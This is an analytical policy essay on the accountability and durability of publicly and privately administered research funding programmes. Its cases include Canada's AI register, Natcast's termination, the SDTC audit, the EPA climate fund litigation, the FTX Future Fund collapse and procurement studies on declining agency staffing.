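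When governments publish information without being asked, they choose what to include. In November 2025 Canada released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal departments and agencies. For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry. They found a good deal about what the systems can do and who built them, but little about how much discretion officials keep, what training officials get, or how they deal with uncertain results. They call this "visibility without contestability". They studied only the register, not the systems themselves, and 86% of the systems are for internal use, so many entries may describe tools that few citizens would want to contest. Still, someone whose benefit claim went wrong would learn from the register that a system exists, but not whom to contact to dispute the result.

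### Audits, and the rules auditors check against

It is easier to audit a private body than to get information from it through an information request. Federal grant rules give the funding agency, its inspector general and Congress's auditors access to a recipient's records about an award. A nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year must also hire an accountant to check how it spent the money. Public auditors have no such right to see a foundation's records about its private money, although tax officials can check whether it has met the conditions of its tax exemption.

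An auditor can report a breach only if a rule forbids the conduct. In 2023 the US housing department gave local housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime. Some officials used the cameras to watch tenants, in some cases with facial recognition, and to collect evidence for evictions. When members of Congress asked the department to step in, it found that nobody had broken a rule, because the terms of the grant did not mention such uses. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants.

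In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) studied how often federal grants come with rules about AI. They searched 40,514 funding notices from 2009 to 2024 for terms such as "machine learning" and read the matches. In 407 notices, agencies funded AI or encouraged recipients to use it, but only nine of these set explicit conditions on AI. In one, the Library of Congress barred grantees from using tools such as ChatGPT to write teaching materials. In another, a Justice Department research agency required grantees to hand over AI prototypes for an outside audit.

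The figure of nine out of 407 makes the problem look worse than it is, because many of the notices did not need such rules. More than 100 were for education or training in AI. The 25 notices in sensitive areas such as policing, schools and health care are more worrying. One was for software to predict which people on probation or parole would offend again. Bateyko and Levy found that even in this group, agencies mostly did not mention AI safeguards.

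The study left out defence and intelligence agencies. NSF and the National Institutes of Health are also missing, probably because they post full notices on their own sites. The study therefore provides little evidence about the main public funders of AI research. It also counted only conditions that mention AI, although general rules on data or privacy may cover some of the same risks.

The White House has contributed to the silence on AI in grants. Under both President Biden and President Trump, its instructions on managing AI risks applied to systems that agencies use or buy, but not to grants. An agency that buys a risky AI system has to test and monitor it, but those duties do not apply if the agency gives a city a grant to buy the same system. Agencies can rarely add conditions after they start paying out a grant, so they need to consider AI when they write the grant notice.

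### Appeals and court review

Most applicants want someone to review their own case, and an audit comes too late for that. A private body working for an agency can offer a stronger appeal than NSF's limited internal one, as the fund at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) does.

American telephone companies have to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees the fund, and a private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, runs it from day to day. Every quarter, the nonprofit estimates what the subsidies will cost and adds up the companies' expected revenue. The FCC reviews these figures and divides the cost by the revenue to get the rate that the companies must pay. In early 2022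 the rate was 25.2%, so a company that expected $10 million in covered revenue owed $2.52 million.

An advocacy group, Consumers' Research, argued that the FCC had unlawfully given a private company the power to set this charge. The court rejected the argument by six votes to three. In the 1930s it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their rivals. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal companies only proposed prices, and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The phone fund resembled the second scheme for several reasons:

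- The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board and approves its budget.
- The nonprofit may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear.
- Anyone whom its decisions harm can ask the FCC to decide the matter afresh.
- Its estimates have no effect until the FCC has approved them.

Consumers' Research also complained that the FCC's approval was a rubber stamp, because it nearly always approved the figures. The court replied that approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". It added that a high approval rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might not be paying attention, the FCC and the nonprofit might settle their differences before the figures become public, or the nonprofit's task might leave little room for disagreement.

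This reasoning settles whether the arrangement is constitutional, but not whether the agency is really in control. An agency could meet the legal test by signing a list of 60 grants that nobody on its staff had read. It could show that it had done more by publishing the nonprofit's original ranking alongside its own decisions and explaining the differences.

AI programmes could copy the phone fund's structure. NSF could let a nonprofit rank proposals or requests for computing time. NSF would still control the nonprofit's board, rules and budget, hear appeals and make the awards. The task force that planned the National AI Research Resource wanted to let a private operator's leaders award some of the resources. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this, because *Consumers' Research* concerned a charge that companies have to pay, and a body that only gives out resources has less power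 over people. NSF would also need a lawful way to set up the nonprofit, since the Government Corporation Control Act restricts the creation of corporations to act for an agency. The Commerce Department invoked that act against the chip-research nonprofit Natcast.

An applicant who loses an appeal can sometimes go to court. Judges can overturn an agency's decision if it was unlawful or arbitrary, though they seldom second-guess its view of scientific merit. If a nonprofit recommends awards and an agency makes the decision, the applicant can sue the agency. If the nonprofit runs on a federal grant and makes the final decision itself, the applicant may have nobody to sue, because the nonprofit is not an agency and has no contract with the applicant.

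### Hearings and removal: a Canadian case

Legislators can summon the head of a private foundation or a public official, but they have much more leverage over a body that will need public money next year. Canada used audit, hearings and removal together against Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a private nonprofit that depended on public funds.

Parliament created the foundation in 2001 to award grants for clean technology at arm's length from ministers. The government committed 2.1 billion Canadian dollars to it over two decades. The government appointed seven of the 15 directors, and a group of "members" representing people and organisations that work on such technology chose the other eight.

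In February 2023 the industry department received allegations of mismanagement at the foundation, and in November the Auditor General began an audit. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) covers 58 projects, of which ten, worth $59 million, were ineligible for the funding they had been awarded. Some did not involve a new technology, and others promised unreasonably large environmental benefits. That share overstates how common the problem was, because the auditors chose 16 of the projects in response to the allegations. The other 42 were a representative sample of the remaining projects, and four of them were ineligible. From this the auditors estimated that about 16 of the 168 projects they had not checked were also ineligible, which would make 26 out of 226, or 12%.

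The auditors also found 90 cases, connected to nearly $76 million in funding, in which the foundation's records showed a breach of its conflict-of-interest policies. In 63 of these, directors with declared conflicts took part in two votes on pandemic relief for all the funded companies. The other 27 cases accounted for about $64 million of the funding. Some directors replied that the minutes were wrong, and that lawyers had told them they could vote on the relief payments. In another 96 cases, directors had declared a conflict and stepped aside. The auditors could not tell whether the foundation would have made different awards if every director with a conflict had stepped aside.

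The foundation's internal checks had also weakened. The law required 15 members, but by 2020 there were only two, because the board had agreed to leave vacancies unfilled. Those two, one of whom was the foundation's outside lawyer, then appointed five directors, although the rules required at least five members for a valid decision.

The industry department could have discovered much of this itself, since it had the right to audit the foundation and received the minutes of board meetings. It knew that no board member had recused themselves from the relief votes. It did not follow up when one of its employees warned that a project might break the funding agreement. As with the diabetes records in *Forsham*, the government did not use its right to inspect. Outsiders learned about the problems because people who had worked at the foundation complained.

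On 4 June 2024, the day the audit came out, the industry minister announced that he would close the foundation and move its work to the National Research Council, a government body. Nine days later, the Auditor General gave her opening statement, *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (Hogan, 2024), to a parliamentary committee and took questions. The committee had already asked for details of each breach and was still waiting for answers, according to the House of Commons of Canada. The Commons also ordered the government to produce documents about the foundation so that they could go to the police. The government handed over only some of them, and the dispute blocked most other Commons business from late September until the session ended in January 2025.

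*Trouble-plagued Sustainable Development Technology Corporation is now officially history* (Lowey, 2026) reports that by March 2025 the Research Council had taken over 167 funding agreements from the foundation, which no longer exists. The ethics commissioner found that the former chair had broken conflict-of-interest rules, and the police opened an investigation, but the government held no individual accountable. New clean-technology projects could get funding again from July 2025.

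Closing the whole foundation was a drastic way to remove a few directors, but the government appointed only a minority of the board and could not control it through appointments. The FCC appoints the board of the phone fund's nonprofit, so it can replace the nonprofit's leaders and keep the programme running. But a minister who can replace a board over conflicts of interest can also replace it for funding research that embarrasses the government, so this power is safer if the law limits the grounds for removal.

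The government chose the Research Council because its staff and finances are subject to stricter oversight, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Sustainable Development Technology Fund*. Stricter oversight should make conflicts of interest easier to catch, but it doesn't show that the Council will choose better projects. The department was also a public body, under the same auditors and Parliament as the Council, and it still failed to monitor the foundation.

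### State attorneys general

A state attorney general is the main public supervisor of a charity that spends private money. Donors usually lose control of a gift once they make it, and the people a charity is meant to help are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. American law therefore lets the attorney general act for the public. The office can demand documents, sue directors who misuse the charity's assets, and ask a court to remove them or close the charity. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued Donald Trump's foundation, which agreed to dissolve. A judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million to other charities.

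Attorneys general can also negotiate with a charity before it makes a major change. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure after it accepted conditions, including some about the nonprofit's authority over safety. The two officials thus influenced OpenAI's structure more than Congress had.

Attorneys general have much less power over everyday grants. A foundation's directors can choose badly without breaking the law, so an attorney general usually can't make the OpenAI Foundation fund research on the harms of AI instead of research on disease. A rejected applicant can complain to the attorney general's office, but the office doesn't have to act, and many states have only a small staff for charities. Most attorneys general are also elected and may be tempted to investigate charities their voters dislike.

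A donor can avoid much of this supervision by not using a charity. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so its assets probably belong to Anthropic. Unless the fund's final terms create a charitable trust or something similar, an attorney general would have little basis for objecting if Anthropic decided not to use the money for the fund's public purposes.

### Auditors who work for the company they audit

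Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to another kind of check. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that each would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors about a month before they know what the auditors must check. The commitments are voluntary, so a company in a dispute with its auditor would not clearly be breaking any law.

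An auditor paid by the organization it audits has a reason to be lenient, because the organization can hire someone else next time. Similarly, when the Canadian foundation's board first heard the allegations in January 2023, a special committee of directors chose the foundation's outside lawyer's own firm to investigate. The Auditor General said the investigation could look biased, though not that it was, and even the appearance of bias makes an investigation less useful for restoring trust.

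Financial auditing has had the same problem for longer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from most consulting for their audit clients and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The board is a private nonprofit overseen by a federal agency. Its members were at first so hard to remove that the Supreme Court found the arrangement unconstitutional in 2010, as the Court later recalled in *Consumers' Research*.

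There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to about half the factories in the study, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model.

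The government can also pay for the audit. In the dispute over diabetes drugs, the federal institute hired a scientific society to assess the study under a contract that gave the society direct access to the raw data. The society, which neither side had paid, called the results "mixed" but "moderately strong". It never passed the raw data to the institute, so the data stayed private and the critics still could not check the society's work.

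AI companies could pay for audits without choosing their auditors if each paid a fee into a pool and a public agency assigned the auditors. If companies hire their own auditors, much depends on the contract. An auditor is harder to pressure if it can see internal test results, report serious problems directly to the government and keep its job for a fixed term than if it reports only to the company's managers and can lose the work at any time.

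## Which lasts longer, a public programme or a privately run one?

The powers that let outsiders correct an administrator can also end its programme. Congress can cut an agency's budget because the agency is badly run or, even if it is run well, because Congress dislikes its purpose. Privately funded programmes avoid that risk, but their donors can go bankrupt or lose interest.

### What the survival studies counted

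Political scientists long suspected that government agencies rarely close. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman tested this by looking up 175 organisations that existed within the US government in 1923. He found that 148 of them, about 85%, still existed in 1973. About 0.3% closed each year, roughly half the rate at which American businesses failed.

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% of them had ended. This captures agencies that opened and closed within the period, which a comparison of two dates 50 years apart would miss. Agencies were more likely to end after their opponents came to power. In later work, Lewis found that agencies with some insulation from the president lasted longer than others.

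An agency can outlive most of its programmes, so *After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) counts programmes rather than agencies. It covers every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme when its own party make-up differed sharply from that of the Congress that created the programme.

Comparable figures for charities are hard to find, partly because nobody has to announce a charity's closure. In 2011 the US tax authority removed the tax exemption of about 275,000 nonprofits that had not filed returns for three years, and said it believed most of them had already closed. Foundations' plans are better documented than their survival. In a 2009 survey of American family foundations, 63% intended to exist for ever, 12% planned to close eventually, and the rest had not decided.

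These numbers can't show whether public or private programmes last longer. Most charities are much smaller than a federal agency, so a difference in survival might come from size. Researchers also have to decide what counts as closing. They may count an agency as closed when it merges with another, even if its staff carry on with the same work, but they count a foundation as surviving even if it abandons its founder's cause. A fair test would follow similar public and private programmes from the same starting date. Nobody seems to have done this, so the more useful evidence comes from individual cases.

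### Natcast

Natcast was an attempt to make a public programme last by moving it outside the government. Congress had told the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would develop and test new chip technology. In 2022 it provided $11 billion for the centre and related research. Commerce decided that a new nonprofit, Natcast, should run the centre.

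The planners wanted to protect long-term research from the yearly budget, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). Some of them had in mind imec, a Belgian chip research nonprofit that began in 1984 with full government funding and by 2024 got 75% of its budget from industry.

In 2023 Commerce picked a five-person committee, which chose a board of trustees. The trustees incorporated the nonprofit that October, and Commerce did not sign the founding papers. But Commerce gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws, and they adopted most of its suggestions. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the commerce secretary while the department was planning the organisation.

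In January 2025 Commerce awarded Natcast up to $6.3 billion over ten years to run the centre, on top of $1.1 billion for research on packaging chips, according to the department's *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser* reports that the money was expected to last until 2034. The agreement required Commerce to pay Natcast every year and whenever it reached certain milestones. It left out a standard clause that lets the government end a contract "for convenience", without having to show that the contractor did anything wrong.

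Natcast and the Commerce Department signed their agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before President Trump took office. On 25 August his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Natcast that the agreement had never been valid, so its limits on termination did not bind him. Lutnick (2025) complained that the Biden administration had created an "unaccountable, outside entity" and tried to "tie future administrations' hands". Natcast, which employed 110 people, began mass layoffs within weeks and stopped operating in September.

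### Why the Justice Department called Natcast illegal

Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945 after investigating agencies that set up companies to do government work. These companies could spend federal money with little supervision from Congress. The Act lets an agency establish or acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it.

The Justice Department's lawyers set out their case against Natcast in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). It had three steps:

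- Congress had not authorised the corporation. It had asked for a centre that would operate as a public-private consortium, which was not specific enough. Elsewhere in the same legislation, Congress had explicitly told the Energy Department to create a nonprofit.
- Commerce had established Natcast. It chose the people who chose the trustees, paid for the legal advice and supplied the draft documents, so it did not matter that private individuals had signed them.
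- Natcast acted as an agency. Its only job was to carry out a task that Congress had given to Commerce, and almost all its money came from the government.

The same office had earlier told Commerce informally that the plan was legal, but warned that the question was close. It now withdrew that advice. Natcast did not sue, so no court has decided which answer was right.

The opinion makes it difficult to set up a similar body. When the Supreme Court upheld the American phone subsidy fund, it relied on a federal agency's control of the nonprofit that runs the fund. But the Office of Legal Counsel warned that significant control by Commerce might have made Natcast look even more like an illegal agency, while a lack of control might have made the arrangement an unlawful handover of government power. Congress can solve the problem by authorising a corporation by name. An agency can also hire an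 existing organisation, as NSF did when it chose two university centres to operate its AI computing programme.

### Natcast's side

Natcast (2025) told its members that it was nonpartisan and that Commerce had supervised it closely. The department reviewed its work weekly, approved its budget and had to agree before Natcast could release money for major projects. Natcast had submitted 119 milestones and other pieces of work for review. It had also just received a clean audit from KPMG, although Natcast says the audit covered only the period to September 2024, before the big award.

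People who had worked on the programme disagreed about whether Commerce had too much control or too little. One former board member told Zhang that the department could veto every programme, which would have hampered Natcast. After Trump took office, Commerce stopped giving many of the approvals Natcast needed, so Natcast's research agenda, new awards and investment fund had stalled months before Lutnick's letter. A nonprofit is much less independent than a ten-year agreement suggests if a minister must sign off on each large payment.

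Lutnick could also have ended the arrangement less abruptly. According to Mui (2025), in *‘Semiconductor slush fund’*, the commerce and defence secretaries could have dissolved the consortium together, and Commerce could have replaced an operator that neglected its duties. Replacing the operator would have required evidence of neglect. Lutnick called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists, but Lopez (2026), in *Trump Killed an Effort to Secure Our Technological Future*, says Lutnick offered no evidence of cronyism. Lopez concedes that bureaucracy had slowed Natcast down and that some Republicans resented its choice of Arizona over Texas for a large laboratory. But even Republican officials in Congress told him that Natcast should have been reformed for these reasons, not closed.

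Natcast had about 200 members, including Nvidia, Intel and Apple, but few defended it in public. Many chip companies were hoping for other subsidies from the same department. "The companies are scared," one person told Mui. Universities had their own disputes with the administration. Natcast's board debated whether to resist and decided against it. A wide membership gives an organisation little protection if the members all need favours from the same official.

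### What survived at Commerce

Commerce used different kinds of administrator for several chip research programmes, which allows a rough comparison. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) covers all of them. The laboratories in the table belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce.

| Programme | Who did the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | Natcast, a new nonprofit | Commerce cancelled the award in August 2025 |
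| Institute for computer models of factories | Semiconductor Research Corporation, an existing nonprofit | Commerce cancelled the award in December 2025 |
| Three packaging projects | Two companies and a university | Commerce cancelled one and had not decided on the others by July 2026 |
| 65 research projects | NIST's own staff | One finished and 64 continued |
| A group for sharing measurement research | NIST | NIST closed it in November 2025 |

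The cancelled awards came to about $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. Natcast accounted for $7.4 billion of this, the institute for $285 million and the packaging project for $100 million.

The institute's closure suggests that Natcast would have been at risk even without its legal problem. Nobody accused Commerce of creating the Semiconductor Research Corporation illegally, but Commerce still used a convenience clause to end its agreement with the corporation because the award did not fit the new administration's priorities. The institute closed in February 2026, and the corporation laid off more than two-thirds of its staff.

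NIST's own projects did much better, but they were also less tempting to cut. They had cost about $347 million by the end of 2025, so cancelling them would have freed far less money, and their subjects (such as reference materials for checking the purity of chip ingredients) are rarely politically controversial. In-house work can still be cut, as the closure of the measurement group shows.

Commerce has been slow to replace what it cancelled. In April 2026 it issued a charter under which it will operate the national centre itself. In May, officials told GAO that they had not yet engaged the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, which are all supposed to take part. GAO found no detailed plan or timetable for meeting the law's requirements. It estimated that the change of approach had set planning back by at least two years and led to $64.1 million in closing costs, such as leases.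 Commerce agreed to draw up plans.

Commerce is still spending the money on chips. It has opened a general competition and made three awards worth $900 million, in return for shares in the companies. Its deputy secretary, Paul Dabbar, said the process was meant to be nimble and move at the pace of a business. One former official told Zhang that the choice between this approach and Natcast's depends on whether the government wants to "spend the money and be done with it" or create something that lasts for decades. The programme has so far failed to create something that lasts, which is arguably what Congress had in mind when it asked for a permanent centre.

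### Money already in the bank

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved its nonprofits' money out of the government's hands, a protection that Natcast lacked. In 2022 Congress created the $27 billion Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund. The EPA awarded $20 billion of it to eight organisations to lend and invest in clean energy and efficient buildings, and placed the money in accounts at Citibank.

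In early 2025 the EPA's new head, Lee Zeldin, froze the accounts, then terminated the grants, alleging mismanagement and possible fraud. When Judge Tanya Chutkan asked for evidence of fraud, the agency provided none and instead cited general concerns about oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate* (2026). In April 2025 she blocked the termination and ordered Citibank to pay out some of the money, but an appeal put her order on hold.

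The main issue in the appeal was which court should hear the case. The EPA argued that it was an ordinary contract dispute, which belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can make the government pay compensation but can't make it keep a grant going, so a nonprofit could win there years later and have no programme left to run. In September 2025 a panel of three judges accepted the EPA's argument by two votes to one.

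In *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel on 4 August 2026. Six of the ten judges who took part thought the EPA had probably broken the law by ending the grants over a policy disagreement. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants* (2026) nevertheless describes the court as equally divided on the injunction, which would leave Chutkan's order standing without setting a precedent. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* notes that the one-page decision upheld the whole injunction but left much unclear about what happens next.

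The nonprofits still can't rely on getting their money. On 2 November, Citibank asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the appeals court had said a stay would continue until the Supreme Court dealt with any such request, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Congress has also repealed the section of the law that created the fund, and four of the ten judges relied on that repeal. The repeal took back only money the EPA had not yet committed, so the nonprofits argue it doesn't affect theirs.

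Being paid in advance has helped the nonprofits, but less than they must have hoped. Courthouse News reported that $16 billion was still at Citibank. The nonprofits can argue that this money already belongs to them, whereas Natcast had drawn only about $50 million when Commerce ended its agreement. But a lender that can't lend for nearly two years loses borrowers and staff, even if it eventually wins.

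### When the donor fails

The FTX Future Fund, a privately run programme, collapsed suddenly after nine months. It opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November, as FTX was failing, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

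Grantees then risked having to return money they had already received. The managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made while insolvent, typically going back two years under federal law and sometimes further under state law. Unlike a supplier, a charity that accepted a gift usually can't defend itself by showing that it provided something of equal value in return.

Effective Ventures, which ran a group of charities in Britain and the United States, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's new managers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million in payments. The Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit, decided to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

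When a US agency ends a grant early, it normally still pays the costs the grantee properly incurred before the termination. A researcher who has already spent public money on salaries is therefore unlikely to have to repay it unless the spending broke the rules.

The Future Fund is an extreme case, because its donor was a fraud. It was also unusually exposed, because it relied on the continuing wealth of one company and its founders. A foundation with a diversified endowment would have survived FTX's collapse. Some grantees survived because other donors stepped in. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding.

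### Does a second supporter help?

Suppose a programme has one supporter, and each year there is a 10% chance that the supporter withdraws for good. The chance that the programme lasts five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

A second supporter with the same risk can make the programme more or less likely to last. If the programme needs both supporters, its chance of lasting five years is 0.59 × 0.59, or 35%. If either could sustain the programme alone, it fails only when both have left, so its chance of lasting five years is 1 − 0.41 × 0.41, or 83%.

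This arithmetic assumes that the supporters' troubles are unrelated. Real supporters often share risks, such as a stock market crash that hits several AI companies together. Suppose instead that about half of each supporter's 10% risk comes from events that would drive both away:

| Supporters | Five-year survival, unrelated risks | Five-year survival, half-shared risks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 59% |
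| Two, both needed | 35% | 45% |
| Two, either one enough | 83% | 73% |

A backup supporter is less useful if it faces the same risks as the one it would replace, because both may disappear at once. A pool of four AI companies is therefore less secure than a pool of one company, one government and one old foundation.

Natcast belongs in the row where both are needed, because it had to stay in existence and keep the support of a department that supplied nearly all its money. Putting a private body in charge of a government-funded programme adds another organisation that can fail, and does not reduce the risk that the government stops paying. A private body extends a programme's life only if it brings its own money, as imec eventually did, or has legal rights it is willing to enforce.

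A programme is also more likely to last if it can quickly replace a supporter or administrator that leaves. Suppose a programme has two supporters, either of which could sustain it alone, and can fill any vacancy before the next year begins. It would fail only if both left in the same year. If their risks of leaving are unrelated, the chance of that is 1% a year, so the chance of surviving five years would be 95%. The AI Safety Fund outlived the Meridian Institute because another organisation was ready to take over.

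### Durability against the right to change course

Lutnick had a reasonable point about binding future governments. A ten-year agreement signed four days before a new president took office would have run through two more presidential elections. If every departing government could do this with every programme it liked, elections would decide much less. A long commitment can also protect a bad administrator. Canada put termination to good use when it closed its clean-technology foundation after an audit found conflicts of interest.

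The argument is weaker for Natcast than it first appears, because Congress ordered the centre's creation and has never repealed that order. The Senate approved the 2022 law that paid for it by 64 votes to 33, with support from both parties. Lutnick was entitled to try to change how the previous administration had carried out the law, but he also left the law's requirements unmet for at least a year. Congress's repeal of the climate fund is much easier to defend as a change of mind by elected legislators. The dispute there is about whether a repeal should apply to money the government has already handed over.

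Partners also need to trust a government's promises. New York had committed $1 billion to a research site in Albany that Natcast was to support with $825 million, and companies had spent years helping to design the national centre. One former Commerce official told Zhang that many of them would probably not take part next time. That would make it harder for the next government to recruit partners, whichever party runs it.

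Much of the damage came from the speed of the change. Goetzel writes that Natcast closed with two weeks' notice, whereas federal programmes traditionally get long wind-down periods and sometimes transition funding. A government that had to give a year's notice could still abandon a programme it opposed, but researchers could finish their experiments and another funder would have time to take over the parts worth keeping.

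Private law can make the purpose of a privately run programme even harder to change than that of a public one. Beryl Buck, a Californian who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help people in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States. Within a few years the gift was worth more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which administered it, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It failed, and in 1986 it gave up the trust, which passed to a new foundation in Marin. The programme kept its original purpose after losing both its founder and its administrator, but voters in the poorer counties had no way to change it.

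A rigid purpose is especially risky in AI, where a fund that fixed its research questions in 2021 would have had little to offer on the AI agents that companies use today. Protecting a resource for a long time is easier to justify than protecting every decision about how to use it. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund but leaves the yearly payout to elected politicians. Similarly, ministers could still change who used the British supercomputers that survived the 2024 change of government.

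## What happens to a programme when its agency loses staff and skill?

A programme can decline while its law stays in force and its funding continues, because the officials who knew how to run it have left. Outsiders notice this kind of failure much later than they would notice a cancellation.

### Six steps of decline

Suppose an agency pays for AI safety research and hires a company to supply the researchers' computing time. Its decline might go like this:

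1. Experienced officials leave, because they can retire or easily find better-paid work.
2. The remaining staff take longer to review proposals.
3. To save time, they reuse old contracts and leave out details that a specialist would have insisted on.
4. They stop visiting projects and testing the computing service, and check only that reports have arrived.
5. The company, which now understands the programme better than the agency does, proposes the terms of its own renewal.
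6. The programme keeps its name and budget, but nobody in government can tell whether it still does its job.

Monitoring may suffer first, though the order can vary. Suppose ten officials each work 1,600 hours a year and manage 200 existing awards. Choosing new awards takes 10,000 hours, which leaves 6,000 hours for monitoring, or 30 per existing award. If three officials leave, the other seven have 11,200 hours. They still spend 10,000 hours choosing new awards, because applicants will complain if deadlines are missed, so they have only six hours to monitor each existing award. A 30% cut in staff has therefore cut monitoring time by 80%. Six hours is enough to read an annual report but not to visit a laboratory or rerun a test.

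Losing people can do harm even when the agency replaces them. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Where it lost, the new party replaced many school heads and teachers, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. This small effect came from turnover alone, without a budget cut.

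Researchers have mostly studied the six steps separately. The evidence is strongest on contracts and prices.

### When contracting officers retire

In the US government, a contracting officer negotiates and signs an agency's purchase contracts. *Workload and R&D procurement* (2022) notes that, under federal rules, agencies should allow these officers "wide latitude to exercise business judgment". A contract therefore depends a good deal on how much time the officer had to work on it.

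Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, tested whether overworked officers write worse contracts. Simply comparing busy offices with quiet ones would be misleading, because agencies with difficult purchases hire more officers. Warren instead used retirements, which depend largely on pension rules and should have little to do with what an agency is buying. The study covers 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices over 11 years. An earlier version, Warren and Huff (2012), in *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms*, gives the effects of having 10% more officers:

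| Outcome | Usual level | Effect of 10% more officers | Is the estimate precise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract open to all qualified bidders | 43% | Up 4 points | Yes |
| Fixed price | 85% | Up 1 point | No |
| Service contract substantially changed later | 43% | Down 2.4 points | Barely |
| Contract terminated | 0.8% | Down 0.4 points | Yes |
| Final cost | $2.4 million | Down 3% | No |

An office that lost a tenth of its officers could expect roughly the reverse. Experience also helped. Contracts were about seven percentage points more likely to be open to all bidders where the share of officers with more than 20 years' service was ten percentage points higher.

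Warren and Huff inferred how vague the contracts were from later changes and terminations, which can have other causes, rather than by reading them. They also studied 4.6 million military contracts, where busier officers again ran fewer open competitions and had to renegotiate more often. But busier military officers used fixed prices more, while busier civilian officers used them less, so the theory does not fully explain how rushed officials behave.

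Hiring more officers might pay for itself. Using their smallest estimate of the effect on cost, Warren and Huff calculate that 44 more officers would have saved an average agency $88 million over 11 years and cost about $73 million to employ. The estimated effect on cost is imprecise, so the net saving is doubtful. Over the same period, from 2000 to 2010, government spending on contracts more than doubled after inflation, while the number of contracting officers rose by only 34%.

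### Competent offices and late projects

An agency can also have enough staff but manage them badly. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) examined 96 US federal bureaus from 2010 to 2015. It measured each bureau's competence using a survey that asked employees to rate the quality of their unit's work.

NASA and the nuclear regulator had the highest competence ratings, yet their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the lowest-rated agencies, the departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs, probably because spacecraft are harder to buy than office services. To separate the effect of competence from the difficulty of the purchase, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff. Nobody could have planned for these deaths, and they disrupted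 weak bureaus more than strong ones.

With this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in competence cut delays by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and halved the number of renegotiations. Cooperation among colleagues seemed to matter more than individual skill or incentives. If so, an agency that keeps its best people but breaks up their teams may still perform worse.

The estimates are about ten times as large as those from the simple comparison, so they depend heavily on the method. The deaths may also have delayed contracts directly, regardless of the bureau's general competence. Employees who rate their own unit may be proud of work that outsiders would criticise.

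### What weak buyers pay

An unskilled buyer gives suppliers more room to set the terms. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016, using the text of the contracts to make sure they compared similar purchases. Many officials worked for several organisations, and organisations used several officials, so the data show how prices changed when an organisation switched buyers.

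Officials and their organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for the same item, with about half due to each. If the worst quarter of buyers had done as well as a buyer better than three-quarters of the rest, spending would have fallen by about 12%, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays and overruns.

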